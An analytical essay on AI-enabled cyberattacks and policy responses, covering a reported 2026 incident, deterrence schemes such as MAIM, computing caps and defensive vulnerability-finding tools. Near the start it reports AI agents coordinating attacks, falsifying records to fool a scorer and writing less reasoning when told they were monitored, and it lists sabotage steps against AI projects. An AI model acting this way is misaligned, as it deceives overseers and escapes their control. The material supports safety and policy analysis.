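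Other details count against reading the incident as an attempted takeover. Activity fell sharply on 12 July largely because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Some agents volunteered for experiments that cut short their own runs, which would be strange if they were trying to survive. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to wait. They tried to falsify records to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra herself says they were not trying very hard to hide from people.

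The later steps would require agents that keep a shared aim for months and conceal it from people who are looking for it. None of the incidents involved that. Each step also depends on the one before it. If each of the four had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance. At 80% per step, it would have about a 41% chance. People who agree about what happened in July can reasonably differ by that much or more in their estimates for the whole sequence, because nobody has data on the last three steps.

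*Loss of control* means that an AI acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can reliably stop it. OpenAI's agents met the first condition, but it is less clear that they met the second. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening, though it didn't notice until eleven days after the new message board was created, and its earlier clean-up had kept the agents offline only briefly.

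The agents in these incidents went wrong through persistence, wide-ranging skill and the ability to work without supervision. Companies are trying to strengthen these same qualities, so the incidents are evidence about more general systems. Models from two companies showed related behaviour in tests run by different organisations, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. The evidence is weaker for agents doing other kinds of work, since nearly all the agents in these incidents had been told to hack something and many had been given impossible tasks.

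The danger depends heavily on whether developers can still see what their agents are doing. OpenAI's main new safeguard monitors the reasoning that agents write down. According to MindStudio, when researchers told Astra that another AI was watching its reasoning, it wrote less about its actions, and some of its successful attack attempts included no written reasoning. If other researchers confirm that result, monitoring that would have caught the agents of July 2026 may miss later ones.

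## Using a dominant lead to suppress hostile AI, and how rivals would respond

Some supporters of building AGI think that a more capable and better controlled AI could stop runaway agents and the criminals and spies who misuse AI. Whoever built such a system first would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to find and block hostile AI anywhere in the world. This goes further than any other protective claim for AGI, because a dominant AI could in principle stop people from attempting attacks, while repairing software makes attacks harder.

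*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of AI lead. With the smaller lead, a country could subdue most opponents, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks their power and water systems, but it would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. The larger lead, a "strategic monopoly", would remove that fear and leave every rival at its mercy.

### Three plans for stopping hostile AI

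In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control over a large force of robots. It would keep people from building more dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until they understood them better. It would have to hand over control within 200 years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, and that civilisation is very unlikely to survive it without far stronger policing and global governance. To illustrate such policing, he imagines that everybody has to wear a neck tag with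 cameras and microphones that record them all day. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. Bostrom presents this as a thought experiment and warns that tyrants could abuse it. His argument does not depend on AGI, though better AI would make such surveillance much cheaper.

Dario Amodei's version relies on existing governments. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published two years before he called for a slowdown, he suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and develop AI quickly. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

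### What it would take to stop one gang

Suppose a ransomware gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, in a country whose police leave the gang alone as long as it attacks only foreigners.

| Plan | To find the gang | To stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Access to private computers and networks everywhere | Power to disable machines or send robots in any country |
| Global policing | Monitoring of what runs on people's computers, since a camera around the neck would miss most of it | Officers within reach of every town, and a world body that can overrule governments |
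| Coalition of democracies | Shared intelligence, and records of who buys advanced chips | Help from the host country, in return for rewards or under threat |

The coalition would intrude least on people's lives, but it would have trouble with this gang, which already has its model and hardware. It could offer the host country cheap AI and new medicines in return for arrests. If the host refused, the coalition would have to tolerate the gang or attack computers there.

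Even very accurate monitoring would produce a huge number of false alarms. Suppose one person in a million is planning a serious attack, and software flags 99% of these people but also 0.1% of everyone else. In a world of eight billion people, it would flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people. Investigators would have to check about a thousand people for each plotter, or let the AI decide whom to stop.

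If they depend on AGI, all three plans also start protecting people late. A country has to build the dominant AI before it can police anyone with it, and until then criminals keep getting better tools from the companies competing to build it. An AI that could track down every gang could probably also protect the gangs' victims, which would not require power over other countries.

### How rivals would respond

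Rivals would see an attempt to dominate them long before it succeeded. The result would be a *security dilemma*, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether an American project aimed to stop ransomware or to disarm China, and a system that could stop ransomware everywhere might well be able to disarm China too.

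Papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, take opposing views of how dangerous it would be to use a dominant lead to suppress hostile AI. One contributor, the political scientist Karl Mueller, points out that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than what it can do. A government might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a weapon that would never have worked.

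Governments have considered preventive strikes before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Rivals would probably start with hacking, because a government could find it worthwhile even if it thought domination was unlikely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and thinks a rival's project has a probability *p* of leading to it. An attack that would stop the project with probability *s*, and whose downsides the government rates at *C* on the same scale, is worthwhile if 100 × *p* × *s* is greater than *C*. If secret sabotage has downsides of 1 and works half the time, it is worthwhile once *p* passes 2%. If a missile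 attack has downsides of 50, because retaliation is likely, and works 90% of the time, *p* has to pass about 56%.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over superintelligence soon. It is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious place for a crisis to turn into a war.

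War could also start because the two sides misjudge their relative strength. Officials can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure an AI system's military value, so both sides may expect to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Rendall and colleagues add that a country falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

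### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that these reactions could keep the peace. They compare the situation to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so neither dares to start a war. In *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), each power threatens to disable any AI project that could let a rival dominate it. If everybody believes the threat, nobody starts such a project. If somebody does, the response can escalate in steps:

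1. **Espionage.** Intelligence services read developers' messages and break into their staff's phones to find out what they are building.
2. **Secret sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or the model's weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Attackers delete code, or shut down a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
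4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs damage data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper says the fourth step is probably unnecessary because sabotage is relatively easy. It also argues that defenders could not easily escape the threat by putting their computers underground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

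Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this standoff safer by explaining in advance what they would respond to and how. They also want governments to place large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies with the rules. An inspected data centre that only runs chatbots would then be less likely to become a target.

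The plan does not rely on deterring criminals, because a ransomware gang may have only a few computers and a stolen account to lose, while a superpower has data centres. For terrorist groups and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. If MAIM slowed frontier AI development, it would also slow the arrival of new attack tools, but it would not affect the models that gangs have already downloaded.

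### Why the threat might fail

Nobody has agreed which projects would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI research that runs without people, because it could improve AI very quickly. But AI agents already do much of the programming at AI companies, and there may be no clear point at which they stop assisting researchers and start doing the research alone. A leader could go well past a rival's limit without knowing it existed.

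Progress is also hard to see. Spies can photograph a new data centre, but a better training method may leave no visible trace. Training runs sometimes fail on their own, so sabotage can look like an accident. This helps saboteurs avoid detection but weakens the threat, because a victim who thinks the failure was an accident won't take it as a warning to stop. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, the deterrent works only if governments already believe that their rivals would act.

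The opposite mistake, treating an accident as a deliberate attack, could be worse. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have taken the break-in for the second or third step on MAIM's escalation ladder and responded. MAIM depends on governments interpreting cyberattacks correctly in a crisis, but AI agents increase the number of attacks that no government ordered.

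Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about what happens if cyberattacks stop working. Large AI projects could use their own models to find security flaws and watch for intruders. If sabotage became too hard, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there. Better algorithms could also let developers train powerful models without huge data centres, which would leave fewer good targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it might buy time for safety research, but they cannot say whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than the race it was meant to prevent.

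### Cyberattacks as both danger and remedy

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that they never need to use missiles. They note that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But an intelligence service that wants to use such a flaw for spying has a reason not to report it, which would leave the hospitals and banks that use the same products without a patch.

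Secret attack tools can also leak. In 2017 hackers published a tool the NSA had developed for breaking into Windows. The American and British governments say North Korean hackers used it a month later in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations had not installed it.

A race for dominance would therefore encourage governments to stockpile the kind of weapon that the dominant AI was supposed to suppress. The attacks might be narrowly aimed at first, but if they spread to power plants and cooling systems, as the third step of MAIM allows, civilians could lose electricity.

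### Would the lead be decisive?

A country that is ahead in AI may not be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. So the first country to reach AGI would need a wide lead, and rivals can keep the gap small by copying the leader's methods, stealing its weights or sabotaging its work. Turning better AI into military power also takes time, because the country still has to manufacture the drones and other weapons the AI designs.

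An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might give the leader a wide lead before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader might also lose control of its AI, and so lose its advantage. They do not consider any of these arguments conclusive.

Manufacturing matters less for hacking, since a country could use a new cyberweapon the day its AI wrote it. This makes a brief period of dominance in cyberspace more plausible than lasting military domination. But cyberattacks would be a poor way to suppress criminals, who could rebuild after each one. A rival could also threaten to answer a large cyberattack with conventional or nuclear weapons.

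### Nuclear weapons and North Korea

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 separate weapons would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and one surviving weapon could still destroy a city.

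That calculation considers each weapon separately. An AI that broke into the network controlling all of them could do much better. Fearon's answer is to keep those systems strictly off outside networks. A country facing an excellent missile defence could also smuggle nuclear weapons into its opponent's territory.

Fearon's example of North Korea bears on whether a dominant country could suppress hostile hackers. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon finds that America's enormous military advantage has given it no noticeable ability to make the North Korean government stop its harmful behaviour. That behaviour includes computer break-ins and cryptocurrency thefts that have brought in billions, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Better AI could help banks keep North Korean hackers out, but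 Fearon's argument implies that it would not let Washington force the country to disband them.

Fearon admits that he cannot say what a superintelligence might do, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also warn that false fears of a disarming attack could make governments quicker to launch their weapons in a crisis. Fearon worries most that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. A lead over China would not remove that danger, although he thinks both countries would have reason to limit it.

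### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for seeking dominance is much stronger if China is already seeking it, but public evidence so far suggests that China is not. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. *Against racing to AGI* adds that in 2025 researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. A government that expected AI to decide who ruled the world would probably not let its companies release their models freely.

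Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom both papers cite, found no support in public statements or the available evidence on investment for the claim that China is racing to build AGI. He concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some work for technology companies, which gain if officials believe the story and weaken regulation.

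This evidence is limited because a secret programme would not appear in public statements. Rendall and colleagues themselves also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case they would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to sabotage them. That could change if they came to believe the first country to build AGI would use it to rule the others.

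Rendall and his co-authors therefore think that an American push for dominance could create the competitor it was meant to beat. The United States might then lose the race, end up at war, or win with an AI that nobody could control. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on Washington being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

### Could faster development steady relations?

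Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that moving faster toward AGI could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals have or how they would respond to pressure. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI could also help leaders foresee how a rival would see a blockade or sanctions.

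Kreps's argument requires progress to be both fast and visible. She assumes that governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power they use, and she accepts that a country that shares such information may lose out to one that does not. But a race gives developers more reason to hide their progress. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the same collection, expects competition to make international crises more likely. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

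If Kreps is right, inspections and shared test results could provide some of the benefit without faster development. Faster development would also give hospitals and other slow organisations less time to patch their systems before criminals got each new tool, a drawback that her argument about relations between states doesn't cover.

### Aggression abroad and power at home

Some critics regard deploying a dominant AI as an act of aggression, even if it works as its makers intend. Americans would not feel safe if China switched on a system that obeyed the Communist Party and could disable computers anywhere, even if Beijing promised to use it only against hackers. Many people would rather fight than let a foreign government hold that power over them.

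Defenders of AGI can answer that a country could use it to cure diseases and guard its own networks without trying to conquer its neighbours. That is a good defence of AGI in general, but it does not cover a system designed to act inside other countries without their consent. Brundage distinguishes a coalition that threatens force to uphold clearly defined safety standards from a country that strikes because it fears falling behind. A country might accept the coalition's threat if it had helped to write the standards.

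The same system could also threaten the people who built it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. AI agents that obeyed one person would remove that check. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI projects could use such agents to seize power. He doubts that people could safely trust even their own government with an AI of nearly unlimited ability, so he also doubts that racing to build one makes sense.

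A democracy could require several people or institutions to approve each use of the system, and have courts review what it had done. Amodei's coalition would also spread control among several countries. These checks would make abuse harder, but they would also slow the response to an attack. Some AI-assisted intruders already gain full control of a network in about three hours, so governments would be under pressure to let the AI act without prior approval and review its actions afterward.

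## Defending with narrow tools instead of general systems

To defend its network against a ransomware gang, a hospital needs software with fewer flaws, fast patches, and an alarm that goes off while the intruder is still exploring the network. It doesn't need an AI that can act inside other countries. Some critics of AGI argue that tools well short of AGI are enough to build these defenses, and that governments should pay for those tools and block the development of anything more general.

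Defenders can probably do without AGI, but it is much less clear that they can do without general-purpose models, because nearly all the new defensive tools run on them.

### How Aguirre would stop at tools

Aguirre proposes limits on computing because the only known way to make powerful general AI requires an enormous amount of it. The limits are measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Governments would forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so that AI could not work too quickly for people to supervise. Developers could not avoid the training cap by distilling a large model into a small one, because the small model's total would include the computing that went into the large one. Many narrow systems would fall well below the limits; AlphaFold, for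 example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did.

The chips would help enforce the caps. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they could design the chips to stop working unless they regularly receive coded permission, or to connect only to approved chips. A regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal, since nothing travels faster than light. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

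Aguirre admits that such a cap is blunt and, unless governments set it quite low, would probably not prevent a dangerous AGI. He therefore also proposes that a company whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if the company had not been negligent. Its executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The company would be exempt if it showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. A program that finds flaws and reports them to a programmer would probably qualify for the exemption, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably would not.

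Aguirre thinks the threat of ruinous lawsuits would push companies toward building tools. Governments would help through what he calls an Apollo project, including a national effort to rewrite existing software so that people can verify it is secure.

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the web version of a chapter from Keep The Future Human, argues that AGI would make terrorists and rogue states far more dangerous without giving anyone a matching ability to stop them. That claim goes too far for cyberattacks, since better models have also helped defenders find flaws, though the main dispute is whether this help matches the harm.

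### Defensive acceleration

In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants people to accelerate technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software and better protection against epidemics, ahead of those that make attacks easier. If this works, AI can spread widely with less damage, and nobody has to decide in advance who deserves to have it.

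Companies invest too little in secure free software because it protects everybody, including those who paid nothing for it, so Buterin favours funding it as a public good. In a 2025 sequel he also proposed liability rules and, if those proved too weak, an emergency measure under which large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. These bodies could cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

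Aguirre would cap AI first and build defences while the cap is in place. Buterin would start with defences and hold off on slowing AI unless it became necessary. Aguirre recommends Buterin's agenda as a source of defensive tools, and both plans depend on how well those tools work.

### Finding and fixing flaws automatically

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code with no human help. They found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and the average patch took 45 minutes.

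The systems patched four-fifths of the flaws they found, which is a good result. But planted flaws may be easier than natural ones, and a patch that passes a competition's tests may still break something in a hospital. The systems also combined older program-analysis tools with general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they were not narrow AI.

DARPA had the finalists publish their systems for anyone to use. Since then, Google DeepMind has said that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, with people reviewing each one. The security company AISLE runs its analyser on proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl, which much of the internet relies on, so it can catch some flaws before release. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISLE staff, credits the company's systems with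 287 published vulnerabilities in 78 projects as of July 2026. These are the developers' own counts, but the flaws are public, so outsiders can check them.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, warns that attackers have stronger incentives than defenders to automate their work and face fewer obstacles in doing so.

### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Some defences remove the causes of flaws, so nobody has to find them one at a time. Programs in C, an old and very common language, can write data past the end of the space they reserved, and an attacker can use this to take control. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind. Google says the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code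 alone.

Translating the old code by hand would take far too long, so DARPA is also funding tools that convert C into Rust automatically. A translator has to preserve everything the program does, including odd behaviour that other programs rely on. Rust also doesn't catch a missing check on whether a user may see a file. Of the 95 flaws that Simecek and colleagues studied, 50 were in PHP or JavaScript, which already prevent most memory errors.

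*Formal verification* goes further. Programmers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 7.5 million lines of FreeBSD's core would take about 17,000 person-years.

AI could change this a great deal, because a small, simple program can check a proof that a very complicated AI wrote. Defenders would not have to trust the AI. Aguirre hopes to use such proofs on AI systems too, for example to guarantee that a person can shut one down, but he notes that people can currently prove only simple properties of short programs.

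A correct proof that a program cannot write outside its own memory holds against any attacker, even a superintelligence. However, a proof covers only what the programmers specified, and it assumes that the hardware works properly. It will not stop a thief who has a real password, or protect a program that correctly implements a mathematically weak cryptographic method.

### Catching intruders along the way

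Intrusion detection looks for known malicious software, or for behaviour that is unusual on a particular network, such as an accountant's computer copying a customer database at night. Attackers can evade the search for known software by rewriting their code, as the AI agents of GTG-20006 did, but the theft itself is harder to disguise.

The alarm has more chances to catch a longer attack. If an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated network, and the alarm has only a 10% chance of catching each step, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that detections are independent, which is optimistic because an attacker who evades the alarm once can often do it again. Someone also has to respond in time, and some intruders now take over a network within three hours.

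Modest tools may still compete best at detecting intruders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better than its predecessor at staying hidden. A detector on a hospital's network can also learn from years of that hospital's records, which the intruder has never seen.

### Cheap models and the flaws that Mythos found

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several old flaws that the model had found in important software. Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist of AISLE, then gave cheap models the code that contained some of these flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system detected it, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Most of the models failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, but one small open-weight model worked out the whole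 problem.

Fort had already found the right piece of code for the models, which is a large part of the job. Most of them also still reported a flaw when he gave them the repaired version. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with much less help. Each model received the entire file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, eight times. None of them found either flaw reliably, but they did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function that contained it.

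Fort then built a simple scanner that does the narrowing down itself. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, a second step looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review throw out weak findings. The scanner's results here are for the same FreeBSD flaw.

| What the models received | Result |
|---|---|
| The faulty function, with background (Fort) | All eight models found the flaw |
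| The whole file and a simple request (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 named it as its main finding in 2 of 8 attempts, the other four models never did |
| The whole file, through the scanner (Fort) | GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, a small open-weight model also in 3 of 3 |

GPT-5.4 improved because of the software around it, which supports Fort's view that a well-designed system can make up for a weaker model. But the test had only three attempts, and Fort already knew the answer when he ran it. His search of the rest of FreeBSD's core is better evidence. The scanner went through about 35,000 files in ten hours and produced hundreds of findings, and Fort examined the best 30 or 40 with coding assistants. *System Over Model* reports that some were real, previously unreported bugs, and that a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one and was committing the fix. All the experiments cost less than $100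 in total. Fort concedes that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system found.

Both companies have a commercial interest here, since AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort says matters more than the model, and Semgrep sells tools that narrow down where a model should look. Their results are still reasonably consistent with each other. Cheap models can recognise many serious flaws once they are directed to the right place, and decent software can help direct them there.

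### A larger test

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek and colleagues tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had already found. Each model had four attempts at each flaw, with and without a briefing. The best model found 65, and the best open-weight model found 62. The models would probably find a smaller share of unknown flaws, because the researchers told them which files to examine and an AI had already found every flaw on the list.

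With a briefing, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed were in C, the language used for much of the internet's basic infrastructure.

Combining models helped. Twelve scans split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans with the best single model found 65 for $128. The forty scans run with a briefing together found 84 flaws.

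This gives a rough idea of whether a weaker defender can hold off a stronger attacker. Suppose an attacker's model finds 90% of all flaws and defenders fix every flaw they find. If defenders find 68%, as the best cheap model did, the attacker can use 29% of all flaws. If they find 88%, as the forty scans did together, that falls to 11%, close to the 9% if they had the attacker's model. The real result would probably be worse, because the flaws that every cheap model misses are the ones where a stronger model helps most.

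The strongest models also stand out less for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attack components and join them into complete attacks. Defenders need this ability less than attackers do, because they can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. They still need it sometimes, because a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is real.

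These cheap models are all small and general-purpose. The tests are good evidence that defenders can achieve a lot without AGI or even a frontier model, but they are not evidence for narrow AI.

### Does hacking skill come with general ability?

Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. This makes sense, since an attacker and a programmer fixing a bug both have to read unfamiliar code, form a plan and keep going when it fails. Epoch AI says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, so the skill has not depended on one company's methods.

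Anthropic tried to separate hacking ability from general capability in its next public model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall, which suggests that some separation is possible. The size of the effect is hard to judge because nobody outside Anthropic can compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment. Opus 4.7 was still capable enough to attack a real company in four of Anthropic's misconfigured test runs.

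Other researchers have tried to switch off dangerous knowledge inside a finished model. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) looked for settings that would make two small models forget biology, chemistry or hacking for some users only. They chose the best settings using half of their test questions and checked them on the other half. In the first model, the settings for hacking seemed to work on the first half, but the effect reversed on the second, and the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects suffered. The result may not carry over to a frontier model, because these models have only 1.7 billion parameters and the tests measured their knowledge rather than their ability to hack.

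Adding hacking skill to a model is easier than removing it. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes how researchers turned records of real vulnerabilities into exercises and trained an open-weight model on a teacher model's successful attempts. Their model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1% of the tasks on its first attempt in CyberGym, a test of whether models can trigger known flaws. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a 2026 paper in favour of specialised security models, reports more than 100 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source projects. That figure counts flaws the researchers reported to the projects' owners, who may dispute some of them.

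Even specialised models are rarely narrow. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model built on Meta's general-purpose Llama and reports that it kept its general abilities. Specialising could help where general models are still weak. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found that even the largest models it tested correctly answered fewer than 40% of the hardest questions on a security standard for industrial equipment, including the kind used in power stations and waterworks.

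### What this means for the two camps

If hacking skill mostly comes with general ability, a policy of defending only with narrow tools is very hard to maintain. Every company that sells a better programming assistant also improves the tools available to attackers. A government that wanted to stop this would have to limit programming assistants, which are among the most profitable AI products. Until it did, defenders would need general-purpose models too. They could use cheaper models and run them more often, but not models that were years out of date.

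If developers can build strong defensive tools without making them generally capable, the case for AGI as protection gets weaker. A government worried about ransomware could pay for a model that is excellent at repairing software and mediocre at everything else. It would not need a system that can also run a company or plan a war. Supporters of AGI would then have to point to threats that take broader judgement to counter, such as a criminal who talks an employee into handing over a password.

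The evidence so far is in between, and Aguirre's plan fits it better than the slogan "narrow tools" suggests. He would allow general systems that were not both highly autonomous and highly capable, but keeping them that way is difficult. He notes that pushing hard on generality, autonomy or capability tends to increase the other two, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. Attackers already use scaffolding to turn general systems into agents.

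### Tools that attackers can use too

*Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey, points out that attackers can adapt the same models that help defenders find unknown flaws. Anyone, including criminals, can download Fort's scanner for free. Fort argues that hiding such tools does not make software safer, and that the people who maintain the software should have them. His argument is persuasive for maintainers with time to fix what the scanner finds, but less persuasive for a hospital that installs their patches a year later.

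The objection applies to some tools much more than others.

| Tool | What defenders gain | What attackers gain from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finder | A list of flaws to fix | The same list |
| Automatic patching | Faster repairs | Little, though each published patch points to a flaw |
| Translation into safer languages | Programs with far fewer memory errors | Almost nothing |
| Formal verification | Proof that code does what it should | Little, though a failed proof can reveal a flaw |
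| Intrusion detection | Early warning | A chance to practise avoiding the alarm |

A government that wanted to help defenders without helping attackers would therefore put more of its money into rewriting and verification. These are the slowest and most expensive items on the list, which is partly why companies have concentrated on finding flaws.

### Ceilings that others ignore

A limit on AI binds only the developers who accept it, and ransomware gangs will not. Limiting the developers who supply their models would eventually affect the gangs too, but they would keep the models they already have. Attackers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work for longer. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and AISI expected further gains beyond that. Aguirre's speed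 limit would slow a huge data centre but not a gang with a few rented machines.

A hostile state is a harder case because it might secretly build AI above the ceiling. Other countries would have to detect and stop it through international enforcement. If they failed, correct proofs about programs would still hold, but defenders who relied on cheap models to find flaws could be badly outmatched.

Limits on computing also become less effective as developers learn to get the same results with less of it. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with frontier models, one that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, the level at which his reporting rules begin. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap by 60% every year.

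Aguirre accepts this and argues that the caps would still provide valuable time. Five years could be enough to rewrite much important software if governments funded the work right away. But he promises that his plan would affect only a few large companies and avoid intrusive surveillance, and a cap that keeps falling would eventually cover computers owned by universities and small firms.

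## Agreements to slow down, and the criminals they do not bind

Aguirre's cap on computing would bind more developers if rival governments agreed to enforce the same one. Companies, their employees and lawmakers proposed steps toward such an agreement in 2026. The agreement would have to limit something that outsiders can measure, and each country would need to find out quickly if another was cheating.

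### What an agreement would limit

Governments could limit the number of advanced chips in a country or a data centre. These chips are fairly easy to count, but the limit would treat chips that forecast the weather the same as chips that train a hacking model. A limit on the size of training runs, such as Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, tracks the danger more closely, but it does little about improvements that need no large training run, such as better scaffolding.

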